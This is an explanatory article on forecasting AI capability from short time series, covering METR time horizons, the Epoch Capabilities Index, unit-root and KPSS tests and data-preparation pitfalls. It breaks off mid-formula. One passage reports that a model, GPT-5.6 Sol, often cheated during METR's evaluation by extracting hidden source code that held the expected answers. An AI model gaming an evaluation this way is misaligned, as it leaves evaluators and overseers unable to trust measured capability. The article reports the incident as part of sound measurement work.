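# Forecasting AI capability from short time series when it is unclear whether a jump will last

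## What a sudden jump can mean for a forecast

Trend forecasting of AI capability means fitting a simple statistical model to past measurements of AI systems and extending it into the future. Forecasters use it to estimate when AI systems will reach a given level of skill, or how much computing power the largest training runs will need two years from now. They have little data to work with, since a capability index or a list of training runs may hold only ten to thirty usable points. When a new system lands far above the trend, that one point can change the forecast a lot, and the forecaster has to decide how much of the jump will last.

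Statisticians call the part of a new observation that the forecasting model did not predict a shock. Take an invented case. A capability index has grown by 14 points a year, its trend line now stands at 150, and a new system scores 156, a shock of six points. The forecast for one year from now depends on what kind of jump this is:

- A temporary shock fades, and the series returns to its earlier trend line. The forecast is 150 + 14 = 164.
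- A level shift is a lasting jump after which the series grows at its old rate from a new level. The forecast is 156 + 14 = 170.
- A slope change, also called a trend break, is a lasting change in the rate of growth itself. If the jump lasts and the rate also doubles to 28 points a year, the forecast is 156 + 28 = 184.

The effect of this choice depends on the lead time, which is how far ahead the forecast looks. The forecasts for a temporary shock and a level shift stay six points apart, which is about five months of growth at the old rate. The forecast for a doubled slope rises above both by another 14 points each year. The index would reach 200 in about 3.6 years with a temporary shock, 3.1 years with a level shift and 1.6 years with a doubled slope. For distant dates, a mistake about the slope therefore causes a much larger error than a mistake about the level.

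### The models behind the numbers

The forecast of 164 comes from a trend-stationary model, which is a fixed trend line plus deviations that die out:

y_t = a + bt + x_t, with x_t = ρx_(t−1) + e_t

y_t is the value of the index in period t, a + bt is the trend line, x_t is the deviation from that line and e_t is the new shock. ρ (rho) is persistence, the share of a deviation that remains one period later. After h periods a share ρ^h remains, so the forecast for that period is the trend line plus ρ^h times today's deviation.

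Persistence is easier to picture as the half-life of a deviation, which is ln(0.5)/ln(ρ) periods. The half-life is one period when ρ = 0.5, about 6.6 periods when ρ = 0.9, and about 69 when ρ = 0.99. The length of the period matters too, since a ρ of 0.9 means a half-life of about 6.6 months if it applies per month and about 6.6 years if it applies per year. In the invented case, the forecast is 164 if the whole shock disappears within the year, 167 if half of it remains, and 169.4 if the yearly ρ is 0.9, which is hardly a return to the old line.

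A random walk with drift gives 170. In this model each value is the last one plus an average step μ and a shock that never fades:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + e_t

If the series is a random walk with drift, it has no trend line to return to after a jump. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) compare this model with a trend-stationary one. They write the random walk as y_t = y_0 + μt plus the sum of all the shocks so far. In their trend-stationary model, which sets ρ to zero, past shocks have no effect on today's value. Because shocks accumulate in the random walk, its forecast errors grow with the lead time even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly.

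The two equations are closer relatives than they look. Subtracting last period's value from the trend-stationary model leaves

y_t − y_(t−1) = b − (1 − ρ)x_(t−1) + e_t

The middle term is the pull back to the line. If the series is six points above the line and ρ = 0.5, the pull is three points, so the expected step over the next year is 11 points instead of 14. At ρ = 1 the pull is zero and the equation becomes the random walk with drift, with μ = b. The series then has a unit root, which means that shocks have a permanent effect.

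Neither equation can double the rate of growth. For that the forecaster has to put a break into the line:

y_t = a + bt + S_t[d + c(t − T)] + x_t

T is the date of the break, and S_t is 0 before T and 1 from then on. The size of the level shift is d, and the change in slope is c. With d = 6 and c = 14, the line passes through 156 at the break and 184 a year later. If c is 0 instead, the value a year later is 170, the same as the random walk forecast, but the assumptions are different. Every shock lasts in a random walk, whereas in the broken-line model the jump at T lasts and the ordinary ups and downs around the line fade.

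### The same question in economics

Economists argued for more than a decade over the same question about gross national product (GNP), a country's total output. The older view was that output fluctuates around a steady trend, so a recession should not change the long-run forecast. Nelson and Plosser (1982), in *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*, challenged this view because they could not rule out a unit root in annual series covering 60 to 120 years. Campbell and Mankiw (1987), in *Are Output Fluctuations Transitory?*, asked how much a forecast for five or ten years ahead should change if GNP comes in 1% lower than its history suggested. Using quarterly postwar data for the United States, they concluded that it should change by more than 1%. Cochrane (1988), in *How Big Is the Random Walk in GNP?*, looked at how much output varies over long spans and found little lasting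 effect. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, allowed the trend line one break, in level at the crash of 1929 or in slope after 1973, and most of the series then looked trend-stationary. Christiano and Eichenbaum (1989), in *Unit Roots in Real GNP*, asked whether economists know if output has a unit root and whether they should care. Their whole abstract reads "No, and maybe not." Diebold and Senhadji (1996), in *Deterministic vs. Stochastic Trend in U.S. GNP, Yet Again*, replied that the choice between the two kinds of trend matters a good deal for point forecasts, and that long spans of data can inform it.

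Two ideas from that dispute carry over to AI series. First, in Perron's view, nearly all shocks fade and only a rare few last, which in his data were the crash and the oil price shock. A forecaster who accepts this needs a reason to count a particular jump among the rare few. Second, a shock to a series with a unit root need not last in full. Campbell and Mankiw give the example of a random walk in which a fraction θ of each shock reverses in the next period. A shock then moves the forecast by 1 − θ of its size at every lead time. With θ = 0.5, the invented jump leaves the index three points above the old line permanently, and next year's forecast is 167. A temporary shock with half of it left gives the same forecast for next year, but the forecast for the following year is 181 here and 179.5 if the temporary deviation halves again.

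### Three kinds of AI series

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes their time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people between one second and about 30 hours. Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on the tasks, ran AI systems on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each system relating task length to the chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

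That first series had 13 models released between 2019 and 2025, and the horizon doubled about every seven months. It ended at around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then at the frontier. Steady doubling makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so forecasters take the logarithm of each horizon and use the equations above unchanged. They then measure a jump as the ratio of the actual horizon to the one the trend predicted. A system with twice the predicted horizon is one doubling above the line, or about seven months ahead of schedule.

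The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model a single score estimated from many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, reports the index in points on its own scale, and forecasters usually fit a line to the untransformed scores. Epoch's data of 1 September 2026 include 13 record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Their scores rose by 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026, the same rate as in the invented case. Ten models without that kind of reasoning set the records for their own group from March 2023 to February 2025, and their scores rose by 6 points a year.

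The two groups overlap in time. A merged frontier series, which includes only models that beat every earlier model and so can never fall, has 18 models from GPT-4 onward. A six-point jump is plausible on this scale, since o1-mini, the first model in the reasoning group, beat the previous record by 6.6 points.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP) and plot it on a logarithmic scale, usually in powers of ten. It measures an input to AI development, while the other two series measure performance. Developers often do not publish the figure, so many of the points are estimates that outsiders made from the hardware and the length of the training run.

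Kwa and colleagues cite an early calculation by Amodei and Hernandez that training compute doubled about every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, which is more than tenfold a year. They also cite Sevilla and colleagues, who found that growth sped up around 2010 with the start of deep learning. That speed-up is a slope change in the sense used here. The number of points in a compute series depends on which models the forecaster includes. A series limited to the largest training runs of their day probably has ten to thirty.

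### Why a short series leaves the question open

The table shows the expected score in the invented case for each quarter, under each reading of the jump, if there are no further shocks. The old trend rises by 3.5 points a quarter, and ρ is measured per quarter.

| Reading of the jump to 156 | After one quarter | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary shock, gone at once (ρ = 0) | 153.5 | 164.0 | 178.0 |
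| Temporary shock, slow to fade (ρ = 0.9) | 158.9 | 167.9 | 180.6 |
| Level shift (ρ = 1) | 159.5 | 170.0 | 184.0 |
| Level shift with doubled slope | 163.0 | 184.0 | 212.0 |

After one quarter, the forecasts for a shock that vanishes at once and for a doubled slope differ by 9.5 points, so even one new score helps to tell them apart. A level shift is harder to distinguish from a temporary shock that fades slowly, because those forecasts differ by only 0.6 points after a quarter and about two after a year. A single score can fall that far from Epoch's fitted line for reasoning models without any jump. GPT-5 Pro, for example, scored about 2.2 points below the line. Several new scores would help more than one, but the forecaster has to estimate the line, the size of the jump and its persistence from the same few scores.

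The scores also contain error. Epoch's September 2026 data give Claude Fable 5, the latest record, a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, which is wider than the invented jump. Part of a six-point surprise may therefore be error in one model's score that the next model's score does not share, and that part behaves as a temporary shock. A fall back to the old line is harder to see in a frontier series, because a next model at 153.5 would not beat 156 and so would not appear. The series would show only a pause of about five months until the old line caught up. Such pauses happen anyway. For example, nearly a year passed between GPT-4 and the next record in Epoch's table.

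Estimates of ρ also tend to be too low. If an analyst fits a trend line to a series that is really a random walk, the line follows the series' chance movements, so deviations from it seem to fade faster than they should. Campbell and Mankiw cite a simulation with 100 observations in which the true persistence was 1 and the median estimate was 0.91. With a persistence of 0.91, only about 2% of a shock remains after 40 periods, whereas all of it remains at the true value. The bias grows as the series gets shorter, and an AI series with 18 points has less than a fifth of the data in that simulation.

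Formal tests for a unit root have been inconclusive even with the much longer records of economics. Rudebusch (1992), in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, found that trend-stationary and unit-root models estimated from the same data implied very different persistence, and that the tests could not establish which was right. Christiano and Eichenbaum argued that the two models differ only in how far a shock should move the forecast for the infinitely distant future, which no finite record can show. When they added a few terms to the equation for postwar GNP, the result changed from a unit root to a trend line. They thought the right answer was "we don't know" even for a lead time of five years. The ECI record from GPT-4 onward covers little more than three years.

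One way to deal with the shortage is to use evidence from other series. Farmer and Lafond had cost records for 53 technologies, often only 15 or 20 points long and mostly too short for unit-root tests, so they pooled them. They made forecasts from past dates and compared them with the actual costs. On average, the random walk with drift beat the fixed trend line, most clearly at short lead times. This favours carrying a jump forward over expecting it to fade, at least as a starting point. However, their evidence comes from the costs of products such as solar panels, and the result is an average over 53 technologies, so a particular jump in an AI index could still fade.

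## Preparing the data series

Before fitting a model, a forecaster chooses a scale, which AI systems to include, and which version of the measurements to use. Any of these choices can create an apparent jump in capability where none occurred, or hide a real one.

### Choosing a scale

Whether a result counts as a jump depends on the scale, because a jump is a departure from a straight line and a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another. The logarithmic scale that forecasters use for time horizons and training compute also changes which steps look large. In METR's January 2026 figures, o3 had a time horizon of 121 minutes, up from 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 320 minutes, up from 214 for GPT-5. The step to Opus 4.5 is larger than the step to o3 in minutes (106 against 61) but smaller in doublings (0.58 against 1.01).

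Benchmark scores need a different treatment because they cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula behind the ECI:

score = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

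Suppose α is 1 and the best model's capability rises by one unit a year, starting three units below D. The yearly scores are then 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95%. A forecaster who fits a straight line to the first three scores will predict about 37% for the fourth year and see a jump of 13 points. Two years later the same forecaster will see a slowdown, even though capability grew at the same rate throughout.

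For a single benchmark, the logit removes this bend. The logit of a score s is ln(s/(1 − s)), which under the formula equals α(C − D), so steady growth in capability gives a straight line again. But the logit stretches the ends of the scale. Going from 98% to 99% counts for as much as going from 50% to 67%, so near the top a few faulty questions can look like a large gain or loss. Guessing distorts scores at the bottom, since a model that knows nothing will score about 25% on questions with four options. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) adjusts one benchmark by subtracting the guessing rate from each score and dividing by the difference between the highest achievable score and the guessing rate. With a guessing rate of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%.

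No transformation helps once models score close to 100%, and most benchmarks reach that point within a few years. The ECI avoids this problem by estimating C, D and α for many models and benchmarks together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark link the two, so the ECI can place a model from 2023 and one from 2025 on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

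The zero and unit of that scale are arbitrary. For example, adding the same number to every C and D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1, which gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. The ECI rescales these values to 130 and 150, so one original unit is worth about 24 points. A linear trend stays linear after this conversion, but percentage growth has no meaning on either scale. The gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 is 15% on the ECI and 46% on the original scale. A forecaster should therefore fit the ECI in points, without taking its logarithm.

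Although the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon come from different tests, they move together. Ho and colleagues fitted the relation

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85, meaning that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in log horizons. A straight line in C thus corresponds to steady doubling of the time horizon, with one doubling for every 4.5 ECI points or so. The invented six-point jump would be worth about 1.3 doublings.

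A log scale is a less certain choice for time horizons than it seems. METR's method assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI system. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty changes with task length. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task was hardly more difficult than a 5-minute one. By this estimate, going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A system whose horizon crosses the 2-to-30-minute range can therefore appear to jump when its ability has grown only a little.

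Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published log horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The published series therefore seems to track ability well, even where its values in minutes are doubtful. There are no tasks longer than 30 hours, so nobody can say whether the curve is flat or steep beyond that point.

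### Which models enter the series

METR and Epoch usually fit their trends to record-setting models, as METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes for time horizons. In such a series, a return to the old trend after a jump appears only as a pause in new records.

In Epoch AI's data, for example, Claude Fable 5 scored a record 162.5 on 9 June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol followed with 161.1 in early July and Claude Opus 5 with 161.6 later that month. Each was about two points below Epoch's trend line for its date. Neither beat the record, so the frontier series has no points for July and August. Both scores lie inside the 90% interval for Fable 5 and are weak evidence of a fall, but a forecaster who looks only at records would miss them.

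Keeping only records also favours lucky scores. Suppose five models have the same true capability, and their scores contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, roughly what Epoch's interval for GPT-5.4 Pro implies. The highest of the five scores will on average be about 1.9 points too high. Later models must then beat an inflated record, so the series jumps and pauses, as it would after a temporary shock. The effect gets stronger as companies release more models, and weaker if the models' errors have a common source.

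A new record can also beat the previous one by too little to mean much. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, and o3-pro beat o3 by 0.5. An ordinary least-squares fit gives each of these records the same weight as o1-mini's 6.6-point jump.

The other difficulty is that record-setting models are released at uneven intervals. After GPT-4, nearly a year passed before another model set a record. Records then became much more frequent, and seven models set one between October 2025 and June 2026. Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways to check whether this unevenness affected its results.

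| Preparation | What the series contains | Effect of uneven release dates | How a jump appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record models | Every model that beat all earlier ones | Busy periods get more points and more weight | One high point, with a gap after it if progress falls back |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants | Weight follows the release schedules of three companies | One high point, with weaker models after it if progress falls back |
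| Daily maximum | The best score available on each day | Every day has equal weight, and a long wait becomes a long flat stretch | A vertical step |
| Daily interpolated | Straight lines drawn between successive records | Every day has equal weight, without flat stretches | A slope |

The series of named releases is the only one of the four that can fall, but it depends on a judgement about which releases are minor, and it leaves out every other developer.

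Epoch uses interpolation because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. However, interpolation makes a level shift look like a period of fast growth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record of 130 on 20 June 2024, and o1-mini raised it to 136.6 on 12 September. The daily maximum stays at 130 for 84 days and then steps up, while the interpolated series climbs throughout those 84 days at a rate of 29 points a year. Interpolation also uses information from the future. The interpolated value for 1 August 2024 is 133.3, which no released model had reached by then. In a backtest, which gives a method only the data up to a past date, a forecaster would have to stop the series at the last record known by that date.

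From GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, both daily series contain about 1,180 values, but these come from just 18 records. A standard error that treats the values as separate measurements will be far too small. In the daily maximum, nearly every value equals the one before, so an estimate of persistence will be close to 1 whether or not real shocks last. Epoch's main conclusions held in all four preparations, which suggests that they do not depend on how it handled release dates.

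Some exclusion rules remove the models that would show a jump. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding tools, therefore leaves out every model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. The reason is sound, but the rule selects models by their result. If a new system raised the longest horizon from 10 hours to 40, the rule would exclude it and the fitted trend would look as steady as before. A forecaster can keep some of the information by entering such a model as "more than 16 hours" and using a method that accepts lower bounds.

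Models can also be missing because nobody measured them. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models. It names GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without a value. When a series skips two or three releases, the next value can look like a jump because it combines several steps.

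### When the measurements change

METR revised its time horizons twice in early 2026. In January it moved to a new set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228, and it updated 53. METR also re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and the values changed even though the models were the same.

| Model | Old tasks (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
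|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The new edition lowered the values for older models and raised them for recent ones, which made the trend steeper. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for the period since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for the period since 2024. The latter change raises growth from about tenfold to about seventeenfold a year. The estimate for the period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had kept its old values for models released before 2023. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones, so the two editions measure slightly different things.

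The revision also changed the size of individual steps. Opus 4.5 was 1.07 doublings ahead of GPT-5 on the old tasks and 0.58 ahead on the new ones. Combining GPT-5's value from the old edition with Opus 4.5's from the new one would give a step of 1.21 doublings, larger than in either edition. A series should therefore use values from only one edition. Where that is impossible, a forecaster can estimate the difference between the editions from models measured in both.

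The second revision, on 3 March, corrected a mistake in the curve that METR fits for each model. The curve has the same form as the ECI's formula:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR had included a penalty on large values of β, which made the curves too flat. METR (2026) explained in a note that month that the penalty had raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak models. The correction cut recent values by up to 20%. The January doubling times, including the 89 days, were calculated before the correction.

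The same note shows how much one model's value can depend on a few tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, had a horizon of 12 hours, but only 7 hours and 11 minutes when the publicly available tasks were excluded. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. In another trial, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its horizon fell to 9 hours despite the better record, because the fitted curve was steeper without those failures.

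Human task times are also uncertain. METR estimates that about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. It had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Many of the longest recorded times are probably too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. By METR's rough calculation, correcting for this could reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%.

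GPT-5.6 Sol is the most extreme case so far. When METR (2026) tested it in June, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depends on how METR treats those attempts:

- As failures, which is METR's usual rule, they give a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
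- As successes, they give more than 270 hours.

METR does not regard any of the three values as a robust measurement. The lowest and highest are at least 4.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at a doubling time of 89 days. A forecaster who applies both the frontier rule and the 16-hour rule will exclude the model whichever value is right. At 11.3 hours it falls just short of Opus 4.6 and does not enter a frontier series, and at 71 or 270 hours the 16-hour rule removes it. Other evidence suggests that the model was not a large jump. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that it was not significantly beyond the state of the art, and its ECI score is slightly below that of Claude Fable 5.

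These errors are correlated across models because METR gives the same tasks to all of them. If it records a two-hour task as four hours long, every model that solves it gets too much credit. Repeating the attempts helps little. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, against about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

An error that affects every model by the same factor is fairly harmless, because on a logarithmic scale it moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. In a February 2026 post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss argues that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold by ignoring how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Correcting for this changes his forecast dates by no more than about a year.

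Errors that affect only part of the series are worse. During 2025 the frontier moved through horizons of one to four hours. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from that December, counted just 14 tasks of that length. If those tasks happened to suit AI systems, all the leading models of 2025 would look stronger than they were. The series would jump and stay high until the frontier reached longer tasks, so the error would look like a level shift rather than a temporary shock.

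Shared errors also change how much a forecaster can learn from more data. Suppose the error in each log horizon has a standard deviation of one doubling. If the errors are independent, the average of ten models has an error of about 0.32 doublings. If 64% of the variance is common to all ten models, the average has an error of 0.82 doublings, and adding more models barely reduces it. However, the error in comparing two models falls from 1.41 doublings to 0.85, because the common part cancels. METR (2026) makes this point in a January note on the limits of the measure. Its error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and a bit smaller for comparisons between models. Even so, METR sees little sense in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

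METR calculates the interval for each model separately, so the published intervals do not show which errors the models share. To include shared errors, a forecaster can draw a random sample of tasks, estimate every model on it, refit the trend and repeat these steps many times. Epoch AI similarly refits its trend to 500 resampled versions of the ECI. *The Customer Is the Builder* resamples the models instead and says that its ranges leave out the uncertainty in METR's tasks.

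### The worked series

The worked example uses the ECI record at half-year steps, because the equations for persistence and average growth assume equal periods. Each value is the highest score of any model released by the middle of that month, so it stays the same if no new model has set a record. For comparison, the last column gives the record on the first of the month, taken from Epoch's data of 1 September 2026.

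| Date | Record model in mid-month | ECI | Change | Record on the first of the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | – | – |
| September 2023 | GPT-4 (carried forward) | 125.8 | 0.0 | 126.2 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.9 | 1.1 | 126.5 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 9.7 | 130.0 |
| March 2025 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.1 | 142.7 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 7.3 | 150.0 |
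| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.9 | 7.9 | 156.2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 9.1 | 162.5 |

The first flat step appears because GPT-4's score is carried forward to September 2023, so the eight values contain only seven separate scores. A test that treats this step as evidence about growth is partly measuring the gap between releases. Interpolating between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus would instead give about 126.4 for September 2023.

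The last value comes from a later edition of the index than the others because Epoch's data of 1 September do not include GPT-6 Astra. Epoch estimates all the scores together, so older scores change slightly whenever it adds models or benchmarks. In the September data, GPT-4 scores 126.2, Claude 3 Opus 126.5 and GPT-5.4 Pro 158.6, each within 0.7 points of its value in the worked series. Using 158.6 for March 2026 would reduce the last step from 9.1 to about 8.4.

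The reading date matters more. Because o1-mini came out on 12 September 2024, a series read on the first of the month misses it. The rise for that half-year is then 3.5 points instead of 9.7, and the next is 12.7 instead of 6.1, so the largest jump appears six months later. Astra also arrived in early September, and the last rise is 6.3 points when read on the first of the month and 9.1 when read in the middle. Over the last three half-years, growth looks steady in the first-of-the-month series (7.3, 6.2 and 6.3 points) but appears to speed up in the worked series (7.3, 7.9 and 9.1).

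## Unit-root and stationarity tests on short series

A jump in an AI series at least partly lasts if the series has a unit root, and fades if the series is trend-stationary. Economists have two standard tests to distinguish these cases. The Dickey–Fuller test assumes a unit root, the KPSS test assumes a trend-stationary series, and each rejects its assumption only if the data would be unlikely under it. With eight or even twenty data points, neither test can establish which case holds. But simulations show which model a forecaster should use when the result is unclear.

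### The Dickey–Fuller test

The test starts from the equation for the pull back to the trend line. Writing that line out in full gives a regression on the raw series:

y_t − y_(t−1) = k₁ + k₂t + gy_(t−1) + e_t, with g = ρ − 1

The constants k₁ and k₂ combine the intercept and slope of the trend line with ρ. The test then has four steps:

1. Regress each change on a constant, time and the previous value.
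2. Read off g, whose true value is zero with a unit root and negative in a trend-stationary series.
3. Divide g by its standard error.
4. Reject the unit root if the result is below the Dickey–Fuller critical value.

The usual t-tables do not work here. Since estimates of ρ tend to be too low, the estimate of g is usually negative even when the true value is zero. Dickey and Fuller therefore worked out separate critical values. For a regression with a trend, the 5% value is about −3.41 in very large samples, compared with −1.64 for an ordinary one-sided test. It is about −3.50 with 50 observations and −3.60 with 25.

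A statistic above the critical value means the evidence is too weak to reject a unit root, but the series may still not have one.

The eight half-yearly ECI values of the worked series give seven changes. The regression estimate of g is −0.59, so estimated persistence, ρ, is 0.41. Taken at face value, this means that a deviation from trend halves in less than five months. The standard error is 0.22 and the test statistic is −2.65, which is not low enough to reject a unit root. With this standard error, the estimate of ρ would have to be below 0.20 for the test statistic to reach the critical value of −3.60. An ordinary one-sided t-test would have rejected a unit root, since its 5% critical value with seven changes and three coefficients is −2.13.

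The tabulated critical values are not exact for a sample of only seven changes. Critical values become more negative as samples get smaller, so the correct one for seven changes is probably below −3.60.

The estimate of 0.41 depends heavily on the start of the series. The regression implies a trend line that rises by 8.1 points per half-year, or about 16 a year. GPT-4 stands 15.7 points above that line in March 2023, 7.6 above it in September 2023, and Claude 3 Opus is only 0.7 above it in March 2024. From March 2025 on, every value is within 0.6 points of the line. The apparent return to trend is therefore mostly GPT-4's lead shrinking while its score stayed the same. Small changes in how the forecaster prepares the series also change the result:

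| Version of the series | Changes | Estimated ρ | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-month records from March 2023 (the worked series) | 7 | 0.41 | −2.65 |
| Mid-month records from September 2023 | 6 | −0.24 | −5.47 |
| First-of-month records from September 2023 | 6 | 0.02 | −2.90 |

The second version leaves out only the first value, and its statistic is far below −3.60. That critical value means little when three coefficients are estimated from six changes, so the result is not good evidence against a unit root. But it shows how much one point affects the test. The difference comes from the flat step, which contains no new measurement.

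Longer series often need extra terms as well. If the shocks are correlated from one period to the next, the forecaster adds earlier changes to the regression, which makes it the augmented Dickey–Fuller test. Each added term leaves one fewer usable observation and adds one coefficient to estimate. With one such term, the worked series would have six changes from which to estimate four coefficients.

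### The KPSS test

Unlike a unit-root test, the KPSS test (Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin, 1992) assumes the series is trend-stationary and rejects that assumption only if the evidence against it is strong.

The forecaster first fits a straight line to the series and records the residuals, which are the gaps between the values and the line. The next step is to keep a running total of the residuals, S_t. If deviations fade quickly, positive and negative residuals soon cancel and the total stays small. In a series with a unit root, the residuals stay on one side of the line for long stretches and the total grows. The statistic is

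KPSS = (sum of all S_t²) / (n²s²)

where n is the number of observations and s² is the variance of the residuals, adjusted for correlation between neighbouring ones. A large statistic counts against the trend-stationary model. With a trend in the model, the 5% critical value for large samples is 0.146.

For the worked series, the fitted line rises by 6.2 points per half-year, and the residuals are 6.1, −0.2, −5.3, −1.9, −2.0, −1.0, 0.7 and 3.6. The sum of the squared running totals is 115.3, which becomes 1.80 after division by 8². The last step depends on how many lags the forecaster includes when adjusting s², meaning how far apart two residuals can be and still count as neighbours:

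| Lags in s² | s² | KPSS statistic | Trend-stationary model at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 0.166 | Rejected |
| 1 | 13.0 | 0.139 | Not rejected |
| 2 | 11.7 | 0.154 | Rejected |

No rule for choosing the lags is reliable with eight observations, so the test result is not usable here. The critical value is also only approximate in a sample this small.

Forecasters often run both tests, which can give four combinations:

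| Dickey–Fuller (assumes a unit root) | KPSS (assumes trend-stationary) | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Does not reject | The series is trend-stationary, so a jump should fade. |
| Does not reject | Rejects | The series has a unit root, so at least part of a jump should last. |
| Rejects | Rejects | Neither simple model fits. The trend may have a break, or one test may have given a false result. |
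| Does not reject | Does not reject | The data are compatible with both models and cannot decide between them. |

The last outcome is common in short series. It means that the sample had too little evidence to reject either test's starting assumption, not that the truth lies halfway between the two models or that both are correct. In the worked series, the tests give this outcome when the KPSS test uses one lag, but they point to a unit root when it uses zero or two.

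### Why a more careful test does not help

A test's power is its chance of rejecting the starting assumption when that assumption is false. The Dickey–Fuller test has low power in short samples, and a rough calculation shows how low. If ρ is below 1, the standard error of its estimate is about √((1 − ρ²)/n). For the statistic to reach −3.5 in a typical sample, the number of observations has to be about

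n = 12.25 × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

This gives 37 observations for ρ = 0.5 and 233 for ρ = 0.9. In half-yearly data, that is 18 years if a deviation halves every six months, and more than a century if it shrinks by a tenth. The calculation ignores the downward bias in the estimate of ρ, which makes rejection somewhat easier, but the ECI record covers only three and a half years.

Measuring more often helps very little, because the length of the record matters far more than the number of points in it. For example, a half-yearly persistence of 0.5 is equivalent to a monthly persistence of 0.89, for which the formula gives 212 observations, again about 18 years.

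A better test could improve the power a little, but the gain is limited because any series with a unit root closely resembles some series without one. If ρ is 0.99 per half-year, for example, 93% of a shock remains after seven half-years, and no test on eight points could distinguish this from a shock that lasts forever. Similarly, adding a random walk with a typical step of 0.1 points to a trend-stationary series gives it a unit root, but the random walk will typically have moved the series by less than 0.3 points after seven steps, and by about 1.4 points after a century. Blough (1992), Cochrane (1991) and Faust (1996) developed general versions of this argument. If a test wrongly rejects only 5% of the series that have a unit root, it cannot reject similar series without one much more often than that.

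The name of the model matters less to a forecaster than how much of a shock will remain at the lead time of interest. Estimating ρ directly would answer that question, but the estimate is biased downwards. For a random walk, the average size of that bias can be approximated by dividing the expected numerator of the regression estimate by its expected denominator. With n changes and a fitted trend, the estimate of ρ should then come out near

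1 − 7.5/(n + 2)

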